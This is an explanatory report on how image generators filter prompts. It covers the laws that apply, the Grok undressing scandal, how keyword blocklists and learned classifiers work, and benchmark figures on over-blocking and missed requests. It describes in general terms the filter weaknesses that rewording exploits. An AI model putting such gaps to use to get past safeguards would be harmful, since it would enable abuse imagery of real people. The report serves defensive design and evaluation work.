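When a user generates something with terms that have "known associations" with child sexual exploitation material, the provider must also add information about how to report such material or get help. A classifier could recognize many of these requests, but this duty is hard to carry out without a word list because the law refers to terms. The list triggers this message, much as Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend, and doesn't have to block anything.

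A different section requires some high-risk services to "identify phrases or words commonly linked to" CSAM. This is closer to a compulsory blocklist, but it isn't among the duties for generators. It could apply to a generator that also belongs to a high-risk group, such as sites mainly for sharing user-posted pornography.

The duties apply to services that can produce certain pornographic or banned material, unless their controls make that risk "immaterial." A developer with very good filters may therefore avoid the duties written for generators, though it may still have to carry out a risk assessment as an ordinary online service. This gives developers a reason to invest in filters, but they have to judge their own filters before they know which rules apply.

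A company's duties also depend on whether it offers the model to the public. A company that supplies a model for other businesses to build into their products generally has only light duties under the standard. The birthday-card company that offers the model to the public could have the full set of duties, even if it can't change how the model works. eSafety allows for this in another note, saying that a provider that can't see or control part of a model has to rely on the measures available to it. For a small company that can't retrain the model, that could mean screening prompts and finished images.

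#### Enforcement against "nudify" services

eSafety has used the standard against services that undress people in photographs. eSafety's *Formal warning* (2025) told one provider in September 2025 that its services had broken the standard for high-impact generators. SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government* reports that three of the most widely used services then left Australia. About 100,000 Australians had been visiting them every month, and students had used them to make fake nude pictures of classmates.

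The provider withdrew access instead of improving its filters. This is unsurprising because a nudify service, unlike a general image generator, can't refuse to undress people and stay in business.

Further codes took effect in March 2026 to keep children away from pornography and other age-restricted material. Two months later, eSafety (2026) ordered another nudify service to comply, and eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026) gave a generator until July 16, 2026 to follow the code. According to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew* (2026), three services had withdrawn by June 26 after enforcement under these rules. The codes restrict who can access explicit material, so a service could need an age check even if its prompt filter worked perfectly.

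These rules give adults much less protection. The regulator, eSafety, explains in its *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) that the codes and standards on unlawful material cover child sexual exploitation but can't address systemic abuse of adults' intimate images. The age-restriction codes can stop a child from seeing a fake nude of an adult, but they don't stop anyone from generating it.

### Duties in the UK and the European Union

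The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users share content to take proportionate measures to "prevent individuals from encountering priority illegal content by means of the service." Priority illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. A generator that neither lets users share pictures with each other nor searches the web can fall outside these duties, regardless of how well its filters work.

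Ofcom, the UK regulator, publishes codes of practice that are more specific than the act. For example, they recommend hash matching for some services. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the corresponding duties, but it may meet them in other ways. Ofcom's 2024 discussion paper on deepfakes lists prompt filters, output filters and cleaning training data as options for model developers. On the scale used for voluntary guidance, this is a description rather than a recommendation.

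Other UK measures concern the tool or the person using it, and none of their offenses depends on whether the developer used a blocklist. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed an offense of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create CSAM. The government later proposed letting authorized organizations test whether AI models can produce such material, which would address the legal obstacle to testing filters. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offense to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent.

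In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" against the systemic risks they identify. This requirement covers a social network as large as X, but not a small company that only hosts a generator. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize making and publishing sexual deepfakes without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Like the UK offenses, it targets the person who makes the image, so it leaves filter design to the developer.

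### Grok and photographs of real people

In January 2026, regulators had to apply several of these rules at once because of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is available inside the social network X and through its own website and app. Users had been asking it to alter photographs of real people, mainly women and in some reported cases children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothing.

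On January 9, eSafety raised its concerns publicly. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued notice raising concerns over use of Grok in X* (2026) notes that reports to the regulator were still few but had recently increased. eSafety asked X what safeguards it had to prevent the misuse of Grok and to meet its obligations under the codes and standards, but didn't tell X which filter to use.

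Other governments went further. Rintoul reports in *Australia's internet regulator launches second probe into X* that Indonesia and Malaysia moved to suspend Grok and that the UK and California opened investigations. In the UK, Ofcom investigated whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act later that month.

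X first restricted image generation through the Grok account on its platform to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced "technological measures" to stop that account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures applied to all users, including subscribers. X also blocked some requests in places where such images are illegal.

The Sizzle's *eSafety demands Elon Musk's X explain anti-CSAM safeguards amid AI deepfake scandal* reported that an early restriction introduced by X did not apply to Grok's own website and app, which would produce explicit nude versions of people's photographs. It also cited the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people on the dark web claimed to have used Grok to make sexualized images of girls as young as 11.

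The regulators focused mostly on results and access. eSafety wanted evidence that the safeguards worked, while Indonesia and Malaysia cut off the service. The subscription requirement and the regional blocks also limited access. Only the ban on certain edits changed what Grok would do for people who could still use it, and that ban restricted a feature without specifying which filter to use.

Enforcing such a rule still requires a filter. A blocklist could refuse "put her in a bikini," but users can describe a bikini without using the word, and the same request is harmless for a drawing of an invented character. The system has to judge the photograph and the instruction together, as OpenAI's does. The "technological measures" in X's announcement could mean a learned filter, a word list or both, so other developers can copy little from it.

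*Grok, guardrails, and the cost of 'move fast' AI* (2026), by the child-protection organization ICMEC Australia, calls the episode a failure of "platform governance" rather than a technical one. It criticizes X for making small changes to safeguards and blocking some regions only after the harm had happened. The criticism is fair, since X let users edit photographs of real people before it had adequate protections. But governance and technology are hard to separate here, because a company that takes the risk seriously before launch still has to build a filter that can recognize it.

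### Whether a rule should name a technique

A rule that names a technique is easy to check. An inspector can count the entries in a keyword library, see when it was last updated and confirm that it covers each category. The developer also knows what to build, which is especially helpful for a small company without lawyers or a safety team.

This gives the inspector limited information. A company could meet the size and update requirements with 10,000 badly chosen terms and three useless additions a week. If officials reward the size of the list, companies have a reason to add ambiguous words, which block requests from nurses and art students while determined users rephrase theirs.

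Techniques named in a standard also go out of date. Between the two Chinese documents, the keyword library moved from a chapter of requirements to a reference annex, and each provider now sets its own limit on repeated forbidden prompts, which suggests that the drafters wanted more flexibility. Australia's standard already covers a language model that reads a policy and judges each prompt, because the standard includes "other safety technologies".

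When a rule sets a result, somebody has to find out whether the company achieved it, and a regulator may learn that a filter is inadequate only when victims complain. No filter catches everything, so a duty to "prevent" CSAM leaves a developer unsure how many failures the regulator will tolerate. Words such as "appropriate" allow for differences between companies, but companies and regulators can disagree about what such words require.

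The regulator also depends on companies to explain what they do, so an outcome rule is much weaker if a company can delay giving evidence for years. eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026), which includes correspondence with Ofcom about Grok, describes a long dispute over an earlier demand for information from X about child sexual exploitation. X challenged the demand in court and lost, then lost its appeal. When eSafety sought a penalty for alleged non-compliance, X argued that the notice was invalid.

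A law is better based on a required result than on a named technique, provided the regulator can test for that result. A rule modeled on China's refusal test could set a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate, which a developer could meet with any filter. Someone other than the developer would have to write the test prompts and keep some of them secret. CSAM tests would also need legal authorization. For image generators, the tests would have to include uploaded photographs, since a text-only test would have missed much of what went wrong with Grok.

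## Keyword blocklists: how they work and where they fail

China's keyword libraries and the word lists in Australia's standard both depend on software that searches a text for listed terms. Developers rarely explain how they do this for prompts, but *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, describes the filters on a family of video generators. Cosmos reduces each word of a prompt to its root form, compares the results with a fixed list of explicit and objectionable words, and rejects the whole prompt if anything matches. A language model also checks prompts for requests that are harmful in less obvious ways.

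### From prompt to decision

Many blocklists need more than single words. The birthday-card company, for example, might ban violence, other firms' cartoon characters and fake arrests of presidents, and discourage customers from printing phone numbers on cards.

Blocklist software first standardizes the prompt by changing capitals to lower case, converting variants of a character to a single version and correcting known misspellings, so that one entry covers all these forms of a word. Lowercasing can cause mistakes, because it makes the surname in "Al Gore" identical to the word "gore".

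Next, the software splits the text into words. Without this step, a blocklist containing "rum" would also block prompts containing "drum". Spaces and punctuation mark most word boundaries in English, but Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so the software needs a dictionary or a trained model to find the boundaries.

It then looks for matches. The company can use five kinds of entry:

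- An exact word, such as "gore," matches only itself.
- A stem matches every form of a word, so "shoot" covers "shoots" and "shooting."
- A phrase matches words in sequence, such as "Captain Biscuit," an invented cartoon character.
- A pair matches when both words appear anywhere in the prompt, such as "president" and "arrest."
- A regular expression for three digits, a hyphen and four more digits catches any short phone number.

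A word's stem depends on the software used to find it. Cosmos looks up root forms in a database of English, so "abacii" becomes "abacus." Cruder programs only cut off endings, and can reduce "universe" and "university" to the same stem.

Each entry also has an action: block the prompt, send it to a reviewer or show a warning. If several entries match, the strictest action applies.

```
check(prompt):
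    text  = standardize(prompt)       # case, characters, misspellings
    words = split(text)
    stems = root form of each word
    hits  = empty list

    for each entry in blocklist:
        if entry is a word    and it is in words:           add to hits
        if entry is a stem    and it is in stems:           add to hits
        if entry is a phrase  and words contain it in order: add to hits
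        if entry is a pair    and both parts are in stems:  add to hits
        if entry is a pattern and it matches text:          add to hits

    if hits is empty: return "allow"
    return strictest action in hits   # block, then review, then warn
```

Here are the results for four prompts:

| Prompt | Matching entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A police officer arresting a clown | None, since the pair also needs "president" | Allow |
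| Captain Biscuit blowing out candles | The phrase "captain biscuit" | Block |
| A balloon with 555-0142 written on it | The phone-number pattern | Warn |
| A panda eating bamboo shoots | The stem "shoot" | Block, wrongly |

The company could make an exception for bamboo shoots, but customers will also ask for photo shoots and shooting stars. It could instead replace the stem with the pair "shoot" and "gun." That would allow the panda prompt, but also prompts for someone shooting a rifle or a crossbow. Narrower entries improve precision but usually reduce recall.

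### Where the terms come from

Developers can start with a specialist's list. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) gathers coded terms for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from its own analysts, the police and technology companies. According to IWF's *Keywords list*, the list grew from 453 entries in 2019 to 5,247 in December 2020, after a research project funded by Nominet, the UK's domain registry. Analysts spent months deciphering slang that offenders were using to search the open web (IWF, 2020). Members had been blocking searches with the shorter list, which lacked thousands of terms already in use. Even when specialists maintain a list, developers can't tell from the list itself which terms are missing.

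A general list of offensive words may have been written for an unrelated purpose. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied a list that other researchers had used to clean C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. The list was originally meant to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A list used for autocomplete can be broad, because a user who doesn't get a suggestion can still type the word. The same entry does more damage when it removes a whole web page or blocks an image request.

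Past abuse is another source of blocklist terms. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a test collection of 6,432 prompts that lead to risky images, used a language model to pick out the keywords in each prompt. In most categories it kept the 20 most frequent, but for logos, cartoon characters and political figures it listed every name that appeared. A developer could do the same with prompts its own reviewers have confirmed as violations. User reports of forbidden images can supply more terms, and appeals against refusals show which entries to narrow or delete.

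#### Updates and other languages

Adding a term takes only minutes, so companies may skip the testing. It makes sense to run each proposed entry over recent prompts first and read some of those it would have blocked. If "shoot" matches 300 prompts from the past week and 280 of them are about plants, photography or stars, the company can fix the entry before any customer gets a refusal. Old entries need review too, because a word blocked during a news story may stay on the list for years.

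Extending a list to another language takes more than translation. Polish nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so the software needs a tool that finds their root forms. The same word can also mean different things in different languages. "Gift" is German for poison, so a birthday-card company that blocked it in all prompts would reject English requests for pictures of gifts. Separate lists for each language avoid this if the software can identify the language of a prompt as short as three words.

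#### Who may see the list

The IWF shares its keywords only with members, and publishing them would teach offenders the terms. Secrecy is harder to defend when a blocklist covers ordinary subjects. Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about their moderation. Artists complained of refusals over ambiguous words, and one user stopped using a tool for fear of setting off arbitrary warnings. The researchers recommend that companies disclose their banned terms and use warnings instead of blocks where possible.

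A company could also keep the full list private but tell users which word caused a refusal. A nurse who asks for a diagram of the cervix would then know what to rephrase or appeal. For coded abuse terms, a general refusal message would be safer.

### Midjourney's banned words

Midjourney, the image generator that blocked Julia Rockwell's placenta picture, has the best-documented blocklist of any commercial service. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists nine blocked terms, including "uterine," "mammary glands," "sperm" and "urethra." Most of them concern female anatomy. Midjourney banned the words as a temporary measure to stop people from making shocking or gory images, and it temporarily suspended some users who typed one.

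Midjourney soon added words from the news to its blocklist. When fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest spread on social media in March 2023, it blocked the word "arrest," which would also have stopped a harmless request for a picture of a clown being arrested. A month later, The Intercept reported how two generators responded to a request for a picture about abortion. Midjourney replied that the word "abortion" was banned and warned that users could lose access for getting around the filter. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's generator at the time, was less clear about the cause, saying only that the request might not follow its content policy.

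Later in 2023, Midjourney replaced word blocking with an "AI moderator," which launched with version 5.1 and also covered older versions, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*. The moderator quickly scans each prompt in context. If it finds a violation, the user can object, and a more powerful AI system reviews the decision. Because that review is expensive, Midjourney limited users to 25 unsuccessful objections a day. The company hoped to give users "an almost 100% chance of getting innocent prompts through."

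Some bans on particular subjects continued. During the 2024 US election campaign, Midjourney blocked images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump and gave escalating warnings to people who kept naming them, according to the Associated Press article *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*. Either a blocklist of the two names or a learned filter could enforce this ban.

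Midjourney's current *Community Guidelines* are less specific. They say that the company blocks some text and image inputs automatically, and that an input it doesn't block may still break the rules, but they don't name a technique or list any blocked words. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same wording in place on September 11, 2026 (*Automatic blocking of certain inputs*, 2026).

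Midjourney has dropped its general word blocking, and it is unclear from its public rules whether a smaller list remains. Its help page *No*, about the option for keeping things out of a picture, contains one clue. The moderation system reads each word after "--no" separately, so a user who excludes "modern clothing" appears to be asking for no clothing and may get a warning. A word list behaves this way, but a learned filter that received the words one at a time could make the same mistake.

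### Measured over-blocking

Anecdotes about refused prompts involving placentas and arrests show that blocklists block innocent requests, but they don't show how often. The most detailed measurements of blocklist errors come from training text, where researchers can examine everything a list removed.

When Dodge and colleagues grouped by topic the pages that the C4 list had removed, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. The list had also removed medical and legal pages, and pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Not all of the other removals were mistakes, because the list was also meant to remove hateful and otherwise offensive language. But a page about breast cancer or a court's ruling on assault has to use some of the same words as the pages the list was meant to remove.

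*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the sexual-vocabulary list used for C4 on sentences that mention people's identities. The list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender (non-transgender) people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. These rates are high because they include only sentences that at least one of four filters, including this one, had flagged. The gaps between groups may also partly reflect how often the other three filters flagged sentences about each group, so these figures don't translate directly into refusals of ordinary prompts.

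A blocklist's bias depends on which words it contains. In the same audit, a list of slurs flagged 3.5% of the transgender sentences and 5.7% of the cisgender ones, the reverse of the other list's pattern, because it contained no vocabulary associated with transgender people. Learned filters were also biased, with three language-model filters each flagging transgender mentions at roughly one and a half times the cisgender rate or slightly more.

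*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) compared a plain word list with several learned filters on three collections of image prompts. The list's precision was between 52% and 58% and its recall between 55% and 69%, worse than every learned filter on both measures. OpenAI's moderation model, using the text alone, had 78% to 79% precision and 70% to 75% recall. The researchers judged each prompt by the picture it produced, so blocking a suggestive prompt that gave a harmless image counted as an error. This affected all the text filters, so it can't explain why the list came last. Forbidden prompts were far more common in these collections than in ordinary traffic, where the list's precision would probably be much lower.

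#### Refusals with an unknown cause

In tests, commercial generators refuse many medical and artistic subjects, but word lists may not be the cause. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested five generators. Each of the six health prompts was moderated in some way by at least one of them. Four generators refused "a breastfeeding baby" outright and also refused portraits of a pole dancer. The exception was Midjourney, which had announced the end of its word blocking the year before.

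*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) looked at prompts that queer artists gave DALL-E 3, a later OpenAI generator. DALL-E 3 refused 401 of the 2,092 prompts (19%), and its moderation favored some artistic styles over others. It could also give different answers to the same prompt. Checking the user's words against a fixed list would give the same answer every time, so at least some of the refusals must have involved something else.

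### Predictable decisions without context

Consistency is one of a blocklist's main strengths. Users in the Chicago study complained that identical requests had different outcomes and that companies gave generic explanations. With a blocklist, the same prompt gets the same result until somebody changes the list, and staff can find the exact entry that caused a refusal and correct it the same day.

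Blocklists also need little computing power. An ordinary processor can compare a short prompt with 10,000 entries in a tiny fraction of a second, while a language-model check usually needs more expensive hardware. Cosmos uses its list as a "first line of defense" before the language model. In that order, a developer can reject an obvious match without running the second check or generating the video.

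Because a keyword blocklist only matches words, it ignores the meaning of the rest of the sentence. A list that includes "shoots" will block a prompt about a panda eating bamboo shoots as well as one in which someone shoots a gun. Blocklists also handle negation badly. A customer who tries to follow the rules by asking for "a pirate party with no blood" will still be refused if "blood" is on the list.

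A keyword blocklist can't detect a lack of consent either, which is why NIST doubted the value of keywords against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The prompt "Put me in a swimsuit" has the same words whether the photograph shows the user or a classmate.

Blocklists also miss requests worded in ways that nobody thought to list. Some people describe a scene in unusual terms, while others deliberately reword a forbidden request. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found that its own carefully built list was vulnerable to deliberate rewording.

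### Harms that suit a short list

The same list did very well on prompts that nobody had reworded. The researchers tested it with an early version of Stable Diffusion. Without a filter, 79.0% of the prompts produced a risky image, averaged over 14 categories. The list reduced this to 11.9%, compared with 24.7% for a classifier that judged the text. (The paper gives the classifier's average as 17.0%, which doesn't match its own figures for the 14 categories.) The researchers had taken their keywords from the test prompts, which probably explains why this result seems to contradict the Wukong results. The test shows how well a list works when it already contains the right words, so it is a poor guide to how the list would handle new ones.

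The differences between categories are more useful:

| Share of prompts that produced a risky image | No filter | Word list | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% |
| Cartoon characters | 82.6% | 3.0% | 58.8% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6% | 22.2% | 11.0% |
| Disturbing content other than horror | 78.9% | 29.4% | 39.3% |

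The list worked best on logos and cartoon characters because they have names it can match. The classifier did badly on these because its makers had not designed it to detect copyright problems. The list was weaker on broad categories such as disturbing content, which includes decay, infestation and many other scenes with no shared vocabulary.

High recall alone does not justify an entry, however. A single keyword identified about 90% of the prompts for bloody images, but a developer who blocks "blood" will also refuse prompts for blood oranges and blood donor posters. Likewise, Apple is one of the brands in the logo category, but blocking "apple" would also block prompts for a bowl of apples. The test could not reveal such mistakes because the collection contains only risky prompts.

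A short blocklist works best for things with distinctive names that have few innocent uses. These include many cartoon characters, public figures whom a service refuses to depict, and exact prompts that have already produced forbidden images. But blocking a name protects only the company's own service. The Associated Press reported that Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told users that people determined to make deepfakes would find other tools that worked better.

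Specialist terms for child abuse also belong on a short blocklist. Developers can reasonably add pairs that combine a word for a child with a sexual term. These pairs will sometimes block a legitimate request, such as an illustration for a sex-education lesson, but the harm they help prevent is serious enough to justify this.

Forbidden requests for adult nudity, gore and most violence share much of their vocabulary with medicine, art and cooking. When a prompt matches a blocked keyword in these categories, the company would do better to pass it to a reviewer or a learned filter than to refuse it automatically.

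## Prompt classifiers and language-model policy checks

When a prompt matches an ambiguous blocklist entry such as "blood" or "shoot," a learned filter can take the rest of the sentence into account before the developer refuses the prompt. Developers can build such a filter by training a classifier on prompts that people have labeled, or by giving a language model a written policy and asking whether the prompt breaks it.

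### Training a prompt classifier

Developers start with a policy, because people can't label prompts consistently until they know the rules. If the birthday-card company allows cartoon violence but forbids realistic injuries, it has to decide in its policy whether to allow borderline prompts, such as a zombie bride or a boxer with a bloody nose.

Staff then collect prompts and label each one according to the policy. Violations are rare, so a random sample of 1,000 prompts might contain only ten. The company would do better to add prompts that users have reported, along with harmless ones that look like violations, such as the panda eating bamboo shoots. Without the harmless ones, the classifier may learn only to flag the word "shoot", which a blocklist could do more cheaply.

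During training, the classifier gives each labeled prompt a score between 0 and 1 for every category. The training software compares the scores with the labels, calculates a penalty for each error and adjusts the classifier to reduce the penalties. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the score the classifier gave the correct answer. For a prompt that is a violation, a score of 0.9 produces a penalty of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 produces a penalty of 2.30, so confident mistakes receive much larger penalties than slight ones. The company tests the trained classifier on labeled prompts that it kept out of training.

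Because the classifier has no access to the policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, it has to infer the rules from what the forbidden examples have in common. If every violent example in the training set involves a gun, the classifier may miss a stabbing, even though the policy forbids both.

The company also sets a threshold for each category. If it sells cards to families, it might choose a much lower threshold for sexual content than for violence.

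#### The cost of labels

Google's hate-speech classifier needed only 200 labeled comments to reach its F1 score of 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. A filter with 90% recall and 31% precision has an F1 of just 0.46.

With 800 labeled comments, the F1 of Google's classifier rose by only about 0.04, but its ROC-AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. ROC-AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a random hateful comment a higher score than a random acceptable one. The extra labels therefore made the classifier noticeably better at ranking comments, which would help a developer who wants to adjust the threshold later.

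If labeling a prompt takes 30 seconds, one person can label 800 in less than seven hours. Labeling 30,000 would take 250 hours, or 500 hours if two people label each prompt. Hate speech is only one category. A developer with ten needs enough examples of each, and has to collect more whenever the policy changes.

### OpenAI's moderation model

Developers can avoid most of this work by using someone else's classifier. OpenAI's free moderation model, a well-documented example, was trained on real data with identifying details removed, synthetic examples and labels from experts. OpenAI also used active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples people label next.

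OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, lists the types of input each category accepts. The scores below come from OpenAI's tests on text when it released the model in September 2024.

| Category | Accepts | Score on text (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Text and images | 0.950 |
| Sexual content involving minors | Text only | 0.872 |
| Violence | Text and images | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | Text and images | 0.822 |
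| Self-harm | Text and images | 0.841 |
| Intent to self-harm | Text and images | 0.826 |
| Instructions for self-harm | Text and images | 0.673 |
| Harassment | Text only | 0.832 |
| Threatening harassment | Text only | 0.637 |
| Hate | Text only | 0.790 |
| Threatening hate | Text only | 0.711 |
| Advice on illicit acts | Text only | 0.747 |
| Advice on violent illicit acts | Text only | 0.725 |

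AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision as a developer lowers the threshold to catch more violations. A perfect classifier scores 1. The model is strongest on sexual content, which is useful for image generators, and weakest on threats and self-harm instructions. But the public data sets OpenAI names for its comparisons with other tools contain material such as tweets, forum posts and Reddit comments, so these scores are only a rough guide to how well the model handles image prompts.

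For each category, the model's response lists the input types the score applies to. If a developer submits an image alone, this list is empty for the text-only categories, including the one for sexual content involving minors. Developers can check the list so that their software doesn't treat an unassessed image as safe.

#### Reading the scores

OpenAI's guide gives the model's scores for a single frame from a war movie: 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and less than one in a million for sexual content. The model flagged the frame because of the violence score. A card company that allows battle scenes but forbids realistic wounds could ignore the general flag and set its own threshold for graphic violence.

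OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the model's scores as calibrated. For example, about 86% of inputs that score 0.86 for violence should contain violence as OpenAI defines it. A developer may define violence differently, and scores that are calibrated on one kind of text may not be calibrated on another.

Some definitions fit image prompts poorly. The illicit category covers advice, such as how to shoplift, so a request for a picture of a shoplifter might not count. The category for intent to self-harm concerns what a speaker plans to do, which a description of a scene rarely reveals. The sexual category fits better because it excludes sex education and wellness, which should help the nurse who wants a diagram of the cervix. No category covers logos or cartoon characters, so the card company would still need a short blocklist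 for Captain Biscuit.

### Giving a language model the policy

A developer can extend a language-model policy check to cover Captain Biscuit by adding one sentence to the policy that is sent to the model with each prompt.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for policy checks that anyone can download and examine. The models work only on text, so they can classify prompts but not images. They produce a decision and a chain of reasoning that the developer can read.

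The card company could write this policy: "Block realistic wounds and corpses. Allow cartoon fights, toy weapons and Halloween costumes." Given the prompt "a zombie bride cutting her wedding cake," the model could classify this as a costume and allow it. If parents complain about zombies, the company can move Halloween costumes to the blocked list, and the change applies from the next prompt. To make the same change to a trained classifier, staff would have to relabel the zombie examples and retrain it.

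These models need training in the general skill of applying a policy. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it rewarded for reaching the same judgments as human experts. The company often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, which is faster than retraining a classifier.

#### Accuracy

For its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave the gpt-oss-safeguard models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expert labels for every policy. The larger model had an accuracy of 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher. With ten policies, for example, a model that judged each one correctly 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right in about 46% of cases. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so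 the accuracy for a single policy is unknown.

The comparison with other models is more useful. GPT-5 with reasoning, a much larger general model, scored 43.2%. The open model from which OpenAI made the larger safeguard model scored 32.5%, so the specialized training helped. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored higher still, at 52.2%.

The models scored closer together on two simpler tests, neither of which consists of image prompts. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 0.83 on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022. On ToxicChat, a dataset of questions that people typed into a chatbot, they scored 0.79 and 0.80, slightly below GPT-5's 0.81. OpenAI used only a short handwritten policy for ToxicChat, and a fuller one might have changed the results.

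OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. The choice between them depends partly on how stable the rules are. A company that has enforced the same ban on nudity for years probably has enough examples to train a good classifier. If it bans a new kind of fake news photograph, it can write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard the same day, long before it has thousands of examples.

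#### Time and computing power

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them at a time, and fits on a single Nvidia H100 data-center chip. The smaller one has 21 billion parameters and responds faster. Both usually write out their reasoning before they decide, which takes longer than producing a score.

In some OpenAI launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing power. The company limits this use in some areas by first running small, fast classifiers, which it sets to catch nearly everything relevant despite many false alarms. Safety Reasoner then examines only what they select. For the card company, a small classifier could clear requests for balloons and kittens and pass requests for zombies to the language model.

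OpenAI sometimes runs the slower check in the background so that users don't have to wait for it. This could suit image generators, since a picture often takes several seconds to make. The company could check the prompt during that time and discard the picture if the prompt fails, though that would waste the computing power used to make it.

### Results on image prompts

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested several learned filters, including one of their own, on prompts for Stable Diffusion. Before Stable Diffusion generates an image, its text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, and the list for the end of the prompt summarizes the whole prompt. SafeGuider feeds the 768 numbers in that list into a small neural network, which returns a safety score, and treats the prompt as unsafe if the score is 0.5 or less. For unsafe prompts, a second part of the system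 tries to produce a harmless image instead of a refusal.

The researchers collected 19,860 prompts and trained the network on about 80% of them. These were 9,275 harmless photo captions and 10,585 prompts intended to produce unsafe pictures, in seven categories that included pornography, violence and self-harm. The researchers averaged the penalties for the two groups separately so that the larger group wouldn't dominate the training.

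The table shows results on two collections that weren't used to train SafeGuider. The unsafe prompts come from I2P, a set of prompts from online communities, and many of them avoid explicit words. The harmless prompts are captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

| Filter | Sexual prompts missed | Other unsafe prompts missed | Harmless captions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
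| OpenAI's moderation model | 91.0% | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.0% | 85.2% | 0.15% |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.0% | 89.0% | 1.25% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0% | 47.7% | 35.1% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 33.7% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 1.4% | 0.15% |

The three commercial filters rarely blocked harmless captions, but they missed most of the unsafe prompts. The next two, which developers can run themselves, caught far more unsafe prompts but would be impractical to use because they refused between a third and a half of ordinary captions. Only SafeGuider did well at both catching unsafe prompts and allowing harmless captions. It wrongly blocked 0.70% of a second set of captions, which came from the same source as its training data.

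#### Reasons for caution

The miss rates probably overstate how often the commercial filters fail. Qi and colleagues counted every I2P prompt as unsafe, but *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found that only 32% of the pictures made from I2P prompts were risky. A filter isn't necessarily wrong to allow a prompt that usually produces a harmless picture. The table implies that OpenAI's moderation model has a recall of 9% on sexual prompts, compared with at least 70% in the Wukong study, which judged prompts by their pictures. Most of that gap presumably comes from the choice of prompts and how the researchers labeled them, though the two studies may also have used different versions of the model.

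SafeGuider's results may overstate its accuracy. Its harmless examples are mostly plain descriptions of photographs, such as a woman flying a kite in a park. People who use image generators often add an artist's name, a lighting style or the name of an art website. Some of the unsafe examples have these features too, so the network could have partly learned to distinguish captions from generator prompts. A fairer test would include thousands of harmless prompts from real users, especially artists and medical illustrators. Until somebody runs one, the 0.15% false-positive rate is best understood as applying to photo captions.

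SafeGuider also depends on the text encoder. It missed 5.4% of the same sexual prompts with a later version of Stable Diffusion and 6.4% with FLUX.1, another downloadable generator, but the researchers had to retrain it for one of FLUX.1's two encoders. A developer who replaces the generator may also have to retrain the filter, or run a separate copy of an encoder it was already trained on.

#### A classifier against a word list

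In T2I-RiskyPrompt's tests, much of the word list's lead over the text classifier came from logos and cartoon characters. With those two categories excluded, 18.7% of prompts still produced a risky picture with the classifier and 13.4% with the list.

The classifier did best on explicit pornography, where it cut the share of prompts that produced a risky picture from 97.6% to 1.3%, compared with 2.1% for the blocklist. It did much worse on bloody scenes, where 26.1% of prompts still produced one. Combining the blocklist, the classifier and two image filters lowered the average across all 14 categories to 8.9%, only three percentage points below the blocklist alone.

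T2I-RiskyPrompt contains no harmless prompts, so the 1.3% result for pornography doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless requests. The classifier appears to be the same NSFW Text Classifier that, in Qi and colleagues' test, blocked 35% of COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes. A developer who chose it for its pornography result would also refuse many ordinary requests, such as pictures of people walking their dogs.

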